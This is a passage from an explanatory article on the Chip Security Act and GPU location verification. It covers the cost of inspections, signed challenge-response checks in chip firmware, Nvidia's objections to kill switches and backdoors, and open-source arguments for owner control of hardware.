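Someone then has to investigate. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would give BIS enough extra work for ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million by 2031. These employees would also write the regulations and process licence applications, so they couldn't visit many data centres. A reporting system would be most useful if it directed the few inspectors to the most suspicious sites.

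If the monitoring program works only with the vendor's driver, a researcher who lawfully runs an independent one might also stop reporting. The regulator would need another way to confirm that such researchers are following the rules, and the audits that the Act already accepts would provide one.

### Checks in firmware and hardware keys

A location check can depend much less on the owner's software if the chip itself has a secret key. It could work like this:

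1. A trusted server sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that other software can't read.
3. The server uses the matching public key to check the signature, and measures how long the answer took.

The driver only carries the messages, so an independent driver could carry them as well as Nvidia's. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be. If signing takes 2 milliseconds and the server makes no allowance for this, the maximum possible distance increases by 200 km.

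The vendor's signature on firmware prevents the owner from changing the checks in it. Vendors can add such checks most easily to chips they haven't sold yet, because a new chip's first firmware can include them.

A GPU normally relies on its host computer for a network connection, so neither a hardware key nor signed firmware guarantees that a report will arrive. Someone still has to investigate when reports don't arrive. Only a check that keeps the GPU from running unless it passes avoids this, but it gives someone else the power to stop the owner's machine.

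### Control by the state, the vendor or the owner

Supporters of governance checks argue that better verification would let the United States export more chips. A July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Rules Committee, suggested that checks could bring partner countries larger shipments with less paperwork. Without checks, officials have to either refuse a sale or trust the buyer. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the Act, argued similarly in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach China's military.

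The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, replied in March 2026 that the Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence is stronger evidence that location reports are feasible on a large scale. It doesn't show that they would withstand a determined smuggler, and the Act would have Commerce study the cost of defeating each method.

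Nvidia objects most strongly to remote control and hidden access. In August 2025 David Reber, its chief security officer, argued that GPUs should have neither kill switches nor backdoors, because attackers could exploit them. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme for encrypted telephones whose keys officials could obtain. His argument is strong against any check that can stop a chip, because someone who stole the key could shut down chips used by hospitals and power companies as well as those used by smugglers. Nvidia also has to reassure customers abroad. A few days before Reber made his argument, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

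This objection is much weaker against a check that only reports location. Someone who stole the key to a reporting system might learn where chips were or falsify records, but couldn't turn the chips off. Nvidia's own policy reflects this difference, since it now requires some customers to run reporting software. Owners already have to trust Nvidia's signing key every time a GPU starts. A remote connection would still give attackers another target, so a reporting system should collect as little information as it can.

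Many open-source developers think the owner of a machine should decide what runs on it. The 2007 version of the GNU General Public License applies this principle to consumer products by generally requiring makers that include software under the licence to give buyers what they need to install modified versions, including any keys. The developers' best argument about governance checks is that an owner who can't read a monitoring program can't confirm that it reports only the GPU's location and not, for example, details of a customer's model. Owners also can't fix faults in a program they can't replace, as Tiny Corp found with AMD's scheduling firmware.

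A regulator can't rely on a report if the owner can change the program that writes it. Publishing code that outsiders could compile and compare with what the chip runs would solve part of the problem by letting owners know what the check reports. The chip could also require two signatures on any new check, one from the vendor and one from an independent body, so that neither the vendor nor a government could add a rule alone.

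Owners who want to run any software they like could instead let inspectors into their data centres. The cost of a visit would be small for a company with thousands of GPUs, but might be too much for a laboratory with eight.
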